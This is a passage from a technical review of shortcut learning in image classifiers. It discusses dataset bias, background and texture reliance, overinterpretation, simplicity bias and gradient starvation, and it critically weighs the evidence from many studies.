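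*SpurLens* (2025) searches for cues in models that take both pictures and text. It uses an object detector to rank pictures by how clearly they contain a possible cue, then compares the model's performance at the top and bottom of the ranking. People who checked the highest- and lowest-ranked pictures agreed with the detector about 90% of the time. For 20 pairs of object and cue, the performance gaps hardly changed when researchers recalculated them using people's labels. These checks confirm that the detector can find the cue, but not that the cue causes the gap. Pictures of a bench with a tree beside it, for example, may also show the bench from further away, which could itself affect performance.

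*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to search data for shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier on it. A program learns to compress each picture into 10 or 32 numbers and to redraw the picture from them. Ideally, each number represents one property, such as colour or position. The program then finds the numbers that differ most between the classes. It redraws a picture several times, changing only one of these numbers, so that a person can see which property the number controls and decide whether that property is a legitimate feature.

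In each of six datasets, one of which contained sound recordings, the shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers. The researchers already knew about several of these shortcuts, which makes them easier to recognise. But they also found one that they believe nobody had reported, in a collection of lemon photographs for quality control, where the bad lemons tended to be photographed from closer than the good ones. A heat map has trouble showing this because distance affects the whole picture.

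A classifier trained on these photographs doesn't have to use the distance, though. When Müller and colleagues made heat maps for an ordinary classifier, it seemed to recognise bad lemons by their brown patches, as a person would, but good ones by the background. Photographing both kinds again from the same distance would show how much the classifier depended on the close-ups.

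## Everyday photographs: backgrounds, texture and leftover pixels

The horse tags got into PASCAL VOC because so many of its horse pictures came from one website. A bigger collection from many sources should dilute such accidents, and researchers have since collected millions and then billions of everyday photographs. Two computer scientists had already asked in 2011, when collections were much smaller, whether this would get rid of shortcuts.

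### Name that dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to name the collection a picture came from. It got 39% of new pictures right, compared with 8% for guessing, and the score was still rising as they added training pictures. Some differences were obvious, since some collections had mostly street scenes and others single objects. So they repeated the test with only the cars, cut out of pictures from five of the collections. The classifier got 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly had cars seen from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

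Being able to recognise the source isn't a fault in itself, as with the hospitals. To find out whether the differences mattered, Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. These are some of the average precision scores, on a scale where ranking the pictures at random would get about 5 and a perfect ranking 100:

| Trained on | Tested on PASCAL VOC | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Caltech-101 |
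|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| ImageNet | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 |

The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet's own test pictures but only 36.0 on PASCAL VOC's. The PASCAL pictures were harder, and even the classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored only 35.2 on them, so the drop is not good evidence of dataset bias. It is fairer to compare classifiers on the same test pictures. On ImageNet's test pictures, the classifier trained on PASCAL VOC scored 13.5 points less than the one trained on ImageNet, and the one trained on Caltech-101 did much worse still. Torralba and Efros thought that Caltech-101 should have been retired long before.

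Even the fairer comparison doesn't show that a classifier took a shortcut. If the only cars in a collection are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable program could learn from it to recognise a family car seen from the side.

Adding pictures from other collections also helped less than their number would suggest. For detecting cars in PASCAL VOC, Torralba and Efros estimated that one training example from the LabelMe collection was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example. Matching the effect of 12,500 PASCAL examples would therefore take about 48,000 from LabelMe.

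They also pointed out that a collection needs pictures of an object's usual surroundings without the object. Nearly every photograph of a boat includes water, so a classifier may learn to recognise the water instead of the boat unless the collection also has plenty of pictures of rivers and lakes without boats. They didn't test this, but Lapuschkin and colleagues later found a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC that recognised boats mainly by the water.

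### The same game with a billion pictures

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with collections built to be large and varied. YFCC has 100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned pictures from the internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A modern network trained on a million pictures from each collection correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

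As a check, Liu and He also drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate collections. Networks could memorise which training picture belonged to which sample, but on new pictures their accuracy was about 33%, the level expected from guessing. So the 84.7% accuracy reflects real differences between the collections.

They tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and the scores ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Only the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION scored below 80%. Size didn't make the collections alike, but DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, and that shared source apparently made those two similar.

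It is less clear what the network was recognising. Liu and He thought it was largely content, because blurring the pictures or adding noise lowered the score only moderately, and the network still scored 68.4% on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. But they also found that a tiny network with 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4%, far more than the researchers did, which suggests that the task doesn't require much understanding of the pictures.

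Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, offer a simpler explanation based on picture size. Networks usually need all their pictures to be the same size, here 224 by 224 pixels. Stretching a 100-by-100 picture to that size makes it soft, while shrinking a 640-by-640 picture leaves it crisp. The collections have different mixes of original sizes, so these traces of resizing are a clue to which collection a picture came from.

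To test this, the researchers generated meaningless textures at both sizes and gave them to three networks trained to identify which collection a picture came from. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the small textures to DataComp, where small pictures are typical, and 49% to 57% of the large ones to CC, where large pictures are common. In another test, shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it again lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, though shrinking also removes detail from the picture itself.

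Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure content alone. They used DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and a program then sorted the pictures into three groups by similarity. The best possible pairing of groups with collections placed 47% of the pictures correctly. They call this near chance and conclude that the collections differ far less in content than Liu and He's result suggests.

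That seems too strong. A program that sorts pictures by similarity may well put people in one group and landscapes in another, even if a subtler difference in content would separate the collections better. When Saleknia and Sabokrou trained a simple classifier on the same DINOv2 numbers, it scored 66.9%. They argue that DINOv2 is largely insensitive to resizing. If they are right, most of the classifier's advantage over guessing must come from content.

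For someone building a classifier, the source is a potential cue either way, as it was with the early COVID-19 X-rays.

### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Biologists strap cameras to trees or posts, where heat or movement triggers them to take pictures. Beery and colleagues chose 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten, tested it on nine others and used the last one for tuning. The error rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones.

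Wildlife cameras stay in one place, so each site has nearly the same background in every picture. Each site also has its own mix of animals. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network can label most pictures from that site correctly by recognising the bushes.

The researchers had also drawn boxes around the animals, so they could train and test another classifier on images with most of the background cropped out. Its error was 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio of the error at new sites to the error at familiar ones rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4.

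Background is therefore probably only part of the problem, though the boxes still include some scenery. Cropping also makes the animal fill more of the picture, which would help a classifier anywhere.

These sites were all in one region, with the same species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, where the backgrounds and animals were not in the classifier's training pictures. They propose using a general detector to find the animal, then a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled pictures to identify it. The problem persists, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the Southwestern pictures and others from the African savanna to test a model designed to stay accurate when the region changes.

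### The same object on another background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the backgrounds of photographs. They took pictures from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and grouped some of them into nine broad classes such as dog, fish and vehicle. Then they cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures.

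Cutting and pasting leaves odd edges, which could cause a network to make errors even if the background had no effect. The researchers made two versions of the images. One put each object on a background from another picture of the same class, so a fish might move from one river to another. The other used a background from a random class. Both versions have these edges, so the difference in the network's accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

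These are the accuracies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, after two kinds of training:

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background without the object | 17.8% | 43.6% |

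For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy was 20 points lower on pictures with random backgrounds than on the originals, but the misleading backgrounds explain only 6 of those points. Without the same-class version for comparison, researchers could easily have blamed the background for all 20. The background effect ranged from 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained networks in the study, and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

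Guessing would get 11% right, so the last row shows how much the backgrounds reveal about the class. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these got about 40% to 50% right. The researchers couldn't explain why training on all of ImageNet made networks less dependent on backgrounds. Training on more pictures or finer classes reduced the dependence only slightly.

In the paper's most alarming result, 87.5% of the objects could be placed on a background that made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. These backgrounds came from a search for ones that would fool the network, so the figure doesn't show how likely a photographer is to come across one.

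More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they were also more accurate when the background was misleading. Both results make sense if a good network uses the background as one clue among several and relies on the object when the two conflict. People use context too, for instance when an object is blurred, and a network that does the same isn't necessarily taking a shortcut.

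Training on objects with random backgrounds reduced the dependence. A network trained this way did 17.3 points better on random backgrounds than one trained on the originals, although it did worse on the original pictures. (The artificial bird pictures called Waterbirds use the same cut-and-paste idea for the opposite purpose, to create a misleading link.)

Researchers sometimes test an object on a plain background, but a large black area is unlike an ordinary photograph. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and random noise as separate backgrounds for its control pictures. If a network fails on only one of them, that background probably caused the failure.

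### Fingers around a fish

A cue can also be right next to the object. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a large freshwater fish, and its photographs typically show an angler holding one up. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that their network often identified the tench by fingers against a greenish background.

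They didn't need a saliency map to find this out, because they had designed the network to be easy to explain. The network, called BagNet, looks at small square patches of the picture separately and works out how strongly each one suggests each class. Its score for a class is just the average:

score = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

where *e*₁ is the evidence from the first patch and *n* is the number of patches. Since nothing else affects the score, anyone can look up how much each patch contributed. The drawback is that BagNet ignores how the parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge note that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle would.

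The largest patches were 33 pixels wide and covered about 2% of the picture, too little to contain a whole tench held up for the camera. BagNet therefore had to rely on small features, and fingers were a useful one. A network that isn't limited to small patches might use the fish instead.

Brendel and Bethge found that ordinary networks were similar to BagNet in general. Hiding the patches that mattered most to BagNet lowered ordinary networks' confidence more than hiding random patches did. But that comparison covered many kinds of pictures and didn't test the fingers in tench pictures separately. Covering those fingers and running an ordinary network would show whether it relies on them too.

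The experiment does show that ImageNet pictures can often be classified from small patches alone. With patches 33 pixels wide, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class about 87% of the time. AlexNet, the older network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, did about as well as a BagNet with patches only 17 pixels wide.

### A cat in elephant skin

If small patches are enough, networks may not need to learn the shapes of objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used a program to repaint a cat, for example, with the grey, wrinkled skin of an elephant. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and cats weren't among its top three answers.

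The researchers made 1,280 such pictures covering 16 categories. They showed them to people for 0.3 seconds each and ran four networks on the same pictures. These are the shares of answers that went with the shape instead of the texture:

| | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise. If a network answered "cat" for 11 pictures of elephant-skinned cats, "elephant" for 39 and something else for 50, its score would be 22%, even though it chose "elephant" less than half the time.

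Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, so the preference for texture was not built into that type of network. The BagNet with the smallest patches, 9 pixels wide, had the correct class in its top five answers for 70% of ordinary pictures but only 10% of the repainted ones, which suggests the repainting had removed most of the small-scale clues.

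The texture of an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, unlike the grass under a cow or a tag on a horse picture, so future photographs of elephants will still show it. Relying on this texture becomes a problem when it is missing, as on a statue of an elephant, or misleading, as on a grey, wrinkled blanket.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result. They object that the elephant's texture covered the background as well as the cat in the repainted pictures, which gave texture an unfair advantage. The "texture" also included colours and bits of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on small icons of the objects, which may have made them think of shapes.

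Their own test doesn't make cues compete. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges. To weaken shape, they cut the picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A grid of 3 by 3 breaks up the overall outline, and one of 6 by 6 also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel. Twenty people took the same test, with answers listed as words. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained:

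| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| DeiT | 92.6% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost nearly three-quarters of it when the small parts were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on the shapes of parts ("local shape"), and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

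Both results can be true of the same network, because one test measures which cue the network follows when two conflict, and the other measures which cue it can do without. A network might, for example, add up points, with 3 for the right texture and 2 for the right shape, and need only 1 to name an animal. Shown a cat in elephant skin, it would answer "elephant" every time, by 3 points to 2, so the first test would show a complete bias towards texture. Shown an ordinary cat with the fur smoothed away, it would still have 2 points for "cat" and be right every time, so the second test would show that it didn't need texture.

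The new test has its own weakness because it didn't reduce texture and shape equally. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied on both cues equally would probably still lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave some of each cue and can introduce artifacts.

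Some of the disagreement also comes from how the studies define texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a bottle "texture", though each bottle in it has a clear shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of that local shape. Neither study suggests that the basic ResNet-50 recognizes objects as people do, and both found that different training changed its behavior a great deal. This network seems to depend heavily on small-scale detail, and it tends to classify by texture when texture and outline conflict. The popular claim that neural networks use only texture is much stronger than these studies support.

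Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other collections and found that it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where a field, for example, appears mostly as texture.

### Fifty-one pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, asked how much of a picture they could delete before a network changed its classification. They began with CIFAR-10, a popular collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 1,024 pixels.

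Their program blanks out each pixel in turn and checks how much the network's confidence in its original answer falls. It permanently removes the pixel that matters least, then repeats this with those that remain. The researchers stopped when 5% of the pixels, about 51, were left. To a person, the result looks like a few scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify such pictures got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

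ImageNet pictures were too big for this, because at 299 by 299 pixels each one would have needed about four billion runs of the network. Instead, the program used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered least, removed them 100 at a time and kept the last 10%.

Carter and colleagues then gave the remaining pixels to the original network and also trained new networks on nothing else. For comparison, they trained others on pixels chosen at random. These are the accuracies, using a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and an Inception network for ImageNet:

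| Pixels | Network | CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | ImageNet (10% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Original | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Chosen by the program | Original | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Chosen by the program | New, trained on such pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random | New, trained on such pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

The researchers call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person. They stress that these parts contain "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark". The new networks learned from the leftover pixels of the training pictures and then did well on the leftover pixels of test pictures they had never seen, which rules out memorisation. The patterns might still fail on pictures from another source.

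However, the pixels probably carry more information than they would in an ordinary picture, because a network that had seen the whole picture helped choose them. If the program tended to keep pixels at the top for birds and at the bottom for ships, a second network could learn to predict the first network's answer from the positions of the pixels alone.

Results in the paper's appendix strongly suggest that something like this happened. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested a smaller network, ResNet20, on complete pictures, its accuracy was 92.5%. When they used only the 5% of pixels chosen with a ResNet18, its accuracy rose to 94.9%, almost the same as ResNet18's own. A ResNet18 given pixels chosen with ResNet20 reached only 92.5%. Accuracy depended on which network had helped choose the pixels, not on which one learned from them. It is hard to see why deleting 95% of a picture would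 help ResNet20 unless the choice of pixels passed on some of ResNet18's answer.

Choosing pixels at random can't reveal the answer in this way, so the last row of the table is safer evidence, but it is also less surprising. A random tenth of an ImageNet picture is nearly 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a 95-by-95-pixel thumbnail, which is often easy to recognise. Classifying half the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly from 51 random pixels is more impressive, though colour alone must help with some, such as a ship on blue water.

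The result for the original network doesn't depend on any new training. On average, that network was slightly more confident about the 51 dots than about the complete CIFAR-10 pictures. This shows that the dots were enough for the network, but it doesn't show what the network uses when the whole picture is there. The dots were also specific to that network. Another ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, got only 25.8% right on the same dots.

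In the ImageNet pictures, some of the leftover pixels showed recognisable details, such as the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, or bamboo for a giant panda. The leftover pixels were often near the borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relied heavily on backgrounds. The gradient method may account for some of this border pattern, because when they tried it on CIFAR-10, the leftover pixels also moved towards the edges.

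The paper's introduction compares this to the skin cancer classifier, which it says "was found to base decisions upon presence of rulers". This is another retelling that claims more than the Stanford researchers did.

### Models trained on pictures and captions

Many current models learn from pictures together with text. One of them, CLIP, came closest to the human participants in the test by Burgert and colleagues, who suggest that learning from captions encourages a more human way of recognising things. But captions can't be the whole reason, because DeiT, which learned from ordinary class labels, did almost as well after the 6 by 6 shuffle. CLIP also learned from a far larger collection of pictures, which may have helped as much as the captions.

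A model with a human-like score on this test can still rely on shortcuts, because the test shows what kind of detail a model needs, not whether that detail belongs to the right object. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, for example, matched garbage trucks by a logo. A logo is made of small, clear shapes, so a model that relied on logos would appear to rely on shape.

CLIP dates from 2021, and Burgert and colleagues didn't test newer chatbots that accept pictures. These chatbots may recognise everyday objects far more accurately but still rely on the background when an object is small or unclear. Xiao and colleagues have published their test pictures, so anyone can ask a current chatbot to name the objects and compare its accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds. The test should ideally include newly made composites too, because a chatbot trained on much of the internet may have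 seen the published set.

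## Why training favours the easy cue

A network trained on photographs of cows on grass could learn to recognise the cow, but it often learns to recognise the grass instead. To find out why, researchers build datasets in which two or more cues predict the label. They train a network on these, then test it on images where the cues no longer occur together, to see which one it uses.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is the share of training examples in which the cue points to the right label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the cue, which depends on factors such as the cue's size and how much processing it needs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the same terms but notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically.

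In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each picture, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When both colours were equally reliable, a standard network (ResNet-18) relied more on the circle's colour as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour than the square's, even when the circle's colour was less reliable.

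This may partly explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts, since they usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour each helped networks classify birds on misleading backgrounds.

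In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from how often the shortcut agrees with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut agreed more often with the label.

### One step of training with two cues

A small example shows how a feature's size can outweigh its reliability. Each picture has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and contains two numbers. The shortcut *s* is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 95% of pictures. The intended feature *c* is +1 or −1 and always matches the label.

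The classifier is a logistic regression, like the one that Ribeiro and colleagues trained on wolves and huskies. Its score is

*w*ₛ*s* + *w*꜀*c*

and it answers +1 if the score is positive. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average, over all the pictures, of

*gap* × *y* × *cue*

where the gap is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

Both weights start at zero, so every picture has a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5. The gap is the same for both cues, so it doesn't affect the ratio between their weights. The average of *y* × *s* is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5, and the average of *y* × *c* is 1. After the first step, the weight on *s* is therefore 4.5 times the weight on *c*.

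The score multiplies each weight by its cue, so the shortcut's size counts a second time. The shortcut contributes 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 for every 1 from the intended feature. The classifier now follows the shortcut in every picture, so it gets all the exceptions wrong. If both cues had a size of 1, the ratio would have been 0.9 to 1, and the intended feature would have contributed more from the start.

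Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a more general version for very wide networks. At the start of training, the contributions of the shortcut and the intended feature grow in the ratio

*β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) : *β*꜀

where *α* is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label and *β* is the strength of each cue. In the example above, the strength is the square of the size, which gives 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 to 1 again. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it every few epochs (passes through the data) with the bird and the background separately. The scores from the background rose much faster. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) announces a related proof in its title, for labels that depend on two inputs jointly.

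### Why the better feature then learns slowly

The first step only gives the shortcut a head start. What happens next depends on the gaps, which shrink for every picture the classifier already gets right. If each step changes the weights by 0.1 times the average, the example develops like this:

| | At the start | After 1 step | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on a typical picture | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
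| Gap on an exception | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Average push on the intended feature's weight | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

After 20 steps, the typical pictures have almost no effect on the weights because the classifier already gets them right by using the shortcut, even though they also contain good evidence for the intended feature. The exceptions still have large gaps, but they are only one picture in twenty, so the push on the intended feature has fallen by about four-fifths. The classifier takes roughly 240 steps to get the exceptions right. Without the shortcut, it would have classified every picture correctly after one step.

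*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a theory of it for very wide networks. They proved that when two features are linked in a certain way, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

They illustrate the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every answer right by finding the arrow, and after that nothing in the training pushes it to learn chess. They argue that the harm comes from failing to learn chess as well, not from learning the arrows.

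To test this, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large scores, which stops a network from becoming very confident based on one cue. They used coloured handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the correct label in training and a wrong one in the test. The network trained normally got 23.7% of the test pictures right, and the one trained with the penalty got 68.4%. When the researchers blanked out the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour, but the one trained with the penalty had also learned the digits.

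However, colour was also the more reliable cue in those training pictures, matching the label 80% to 90% of the time. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a rule based on the digit could be right at most 75% of the time. A network trained only to fit those pictures should therefore have used the colour, with or without starvation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simplified model that relying on a spurious cue can reduce the loss on new data from the same source.

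Their other test is better evidence, because the intended feature is plainly visible. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which less than 1% of the training pictures show blond men. A network trained in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% in its worst group. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. This required four settings, tuned separately for the two hair colours.

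### Learning the exceptions by heart

In the two-cue example, the classifier eventually gets the exceptions right. If training went on forever, the shortcut's share of the score would shrink towards zero. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) start from almost the same set-up and ask why real classifiers don't recover this way. Part of their answer is that training stops long before the shortcut's share gets close to zero.

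Training also favours the shortcut because real pictures contain thousands of irrelevant details, which a classifier can use to memorise the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear classifier 1,000 examples with 300 numbers each. One number, of size 1, always indicated the correct label. Another, of size 10, was a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The trained classifier got every training example right, but it scored below 40% on new examples in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

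The classifier had used the shortcut for most examples and the noise for the rest. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and this kind of training tends towards the set with the smallest weights. A large cue needs only a small weight, and memorising a hundred or so exceptions adds little to the weights when there are 298 random numbers to do it with. The classifier had fewer weights than examples, so an oversized model can't be the explanation.

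This seems to conflict with a result from Hermann and colleagues, who found that linear models were hardly biased towards the more available cue. But their examples contained only the two cues, so a linear model had no extra noise it could use to memorise them. It could also make up for a small cue by giving it a large weight. Networks with a layer of nonlinear units did show the bias, and deeper networks showed more of it. In that test, the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the better cue and was right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the better cue.

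### Simple cues and complicated ones

A cue's availability can depend on how complicated a rule it needs, as well as on its size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) compared simpler and more complicated cues in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. A single cutoff on one of the numbers separated the classes correctly 95% of the time. On each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in seven bands, so a rule needed six cutoffs, but with them it would be right every time.

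The networks used the single cutoff and scored about 95% on new examples. When the researchers shuffled that one number between examples, accuracy fell to 50%. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simpler cue, so they were able to learn the bands. On the training examples, the networks scored between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, as Puli's classifier did.

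Shah and colleagues then made pictures with a handwritten zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard networks classified these perfectly. Swapping the vehicles did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when given only the vehicles.

These results are striking, but the images, such as cars placed beneath zeros, are unlike most photographs. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, supported publication but mentioned other reviewers' concerns that its claims were too broad. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because it is hard to say exactly what a "feature" is in an ordinary photograph. They give a rigorous definition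 for networks with one hidden layer.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple coloured shapes in three classes. Each class had its own colour, size, shape and angle, so a network could classify every training picture correctly using any one of the four cues. The test pictures mixed the cues, so that a small blue triangle, for example, might belong to one class by size, another by shape and the third by colour.

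All three types of network the researchers tried relied mainly on colour. Two used almost nothing else, while the third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and angle, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size became the main one.

To measure how complicated each cue was, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% error on the training pictures:

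| Cue | Adjustable numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Angle | More than 273,000 |

The order matches the networks' choices exactly. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by the number of network settings that produce each rule. Earlier theory puts an upper limit on the chance that random settings produce a given rule, and this limit falls exponentially as the rule gets more complicated. Training is therefore much more likely to end up with a colour rule than an angle rule.

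They tested this by disturbing the settings of a network that already used shape, size or angle, then training it again on the original pictures. After larger disturbances, it drifted towards colour. A network that used colour went back to using it even after a large disturbance. But shape survived the disturbances better than size did, although size was the simpler cue and the ResNet had used it more.

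In photographs of faces where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues attributed this to skin colour, but they didn't test skin colour separately. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' answers, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

### Larger networks and rare groups

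Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found cases where larger networks relied more on shortcuts, even though they can learn more complicated rules. They sorted pictures into groups by label and cue, such as blond men or waterbirds on land, and measured the error in the group with the highest error. In training, they gave pictures from rare groups extra weight, so that every group counted equally.

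| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | About 55% |

The large models were better on average. They also fitted every training picture, including those from the rare groups, but evidently by memorising them. (For Waterbirds, a "large model" was a simple classifier with more combinations of features from a fixed network. The network that processed the pictures stayed the same size.)

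Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models end up with the rule that leaves the fewest pictures to memorise. Suppose that out of 1,000 pictures, the background is misleading in 50 and the animal is too blurred to recognise in 100. On this account, a large model would use the background, because that leaves it 50 pictures to memorise instead of 100. A small model can't memorise those 50, and they carry extra weight in training, so it has to learn the animals to get them right.

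Size does harm only if the shortcut holds for a large majority of the pictures and is less noisy than the intended feature. In the artificial data, 90% of the examples followed the shortcut. When the researchers changed this to 50%, the larger models did better on the worst group. Throwing away most of the majority pictures also helped. A large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of only 15.1%. The researchers' mathematical proof covers a much more lopsided case, in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the shortcut.

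The extra weight for rare groups also matters. Sagawa and colleagues found that without it, both small and large models did poorly on the worst group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied ordinary training with several kinds of image and language network. They found that larger networks did no worse on rare groups and sometimes did better. On Waterbirds, larger pretrained networks were consistently better. These results give little support to a general claim that bigger networks take more shortcuts.

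### Features that the answers ignore

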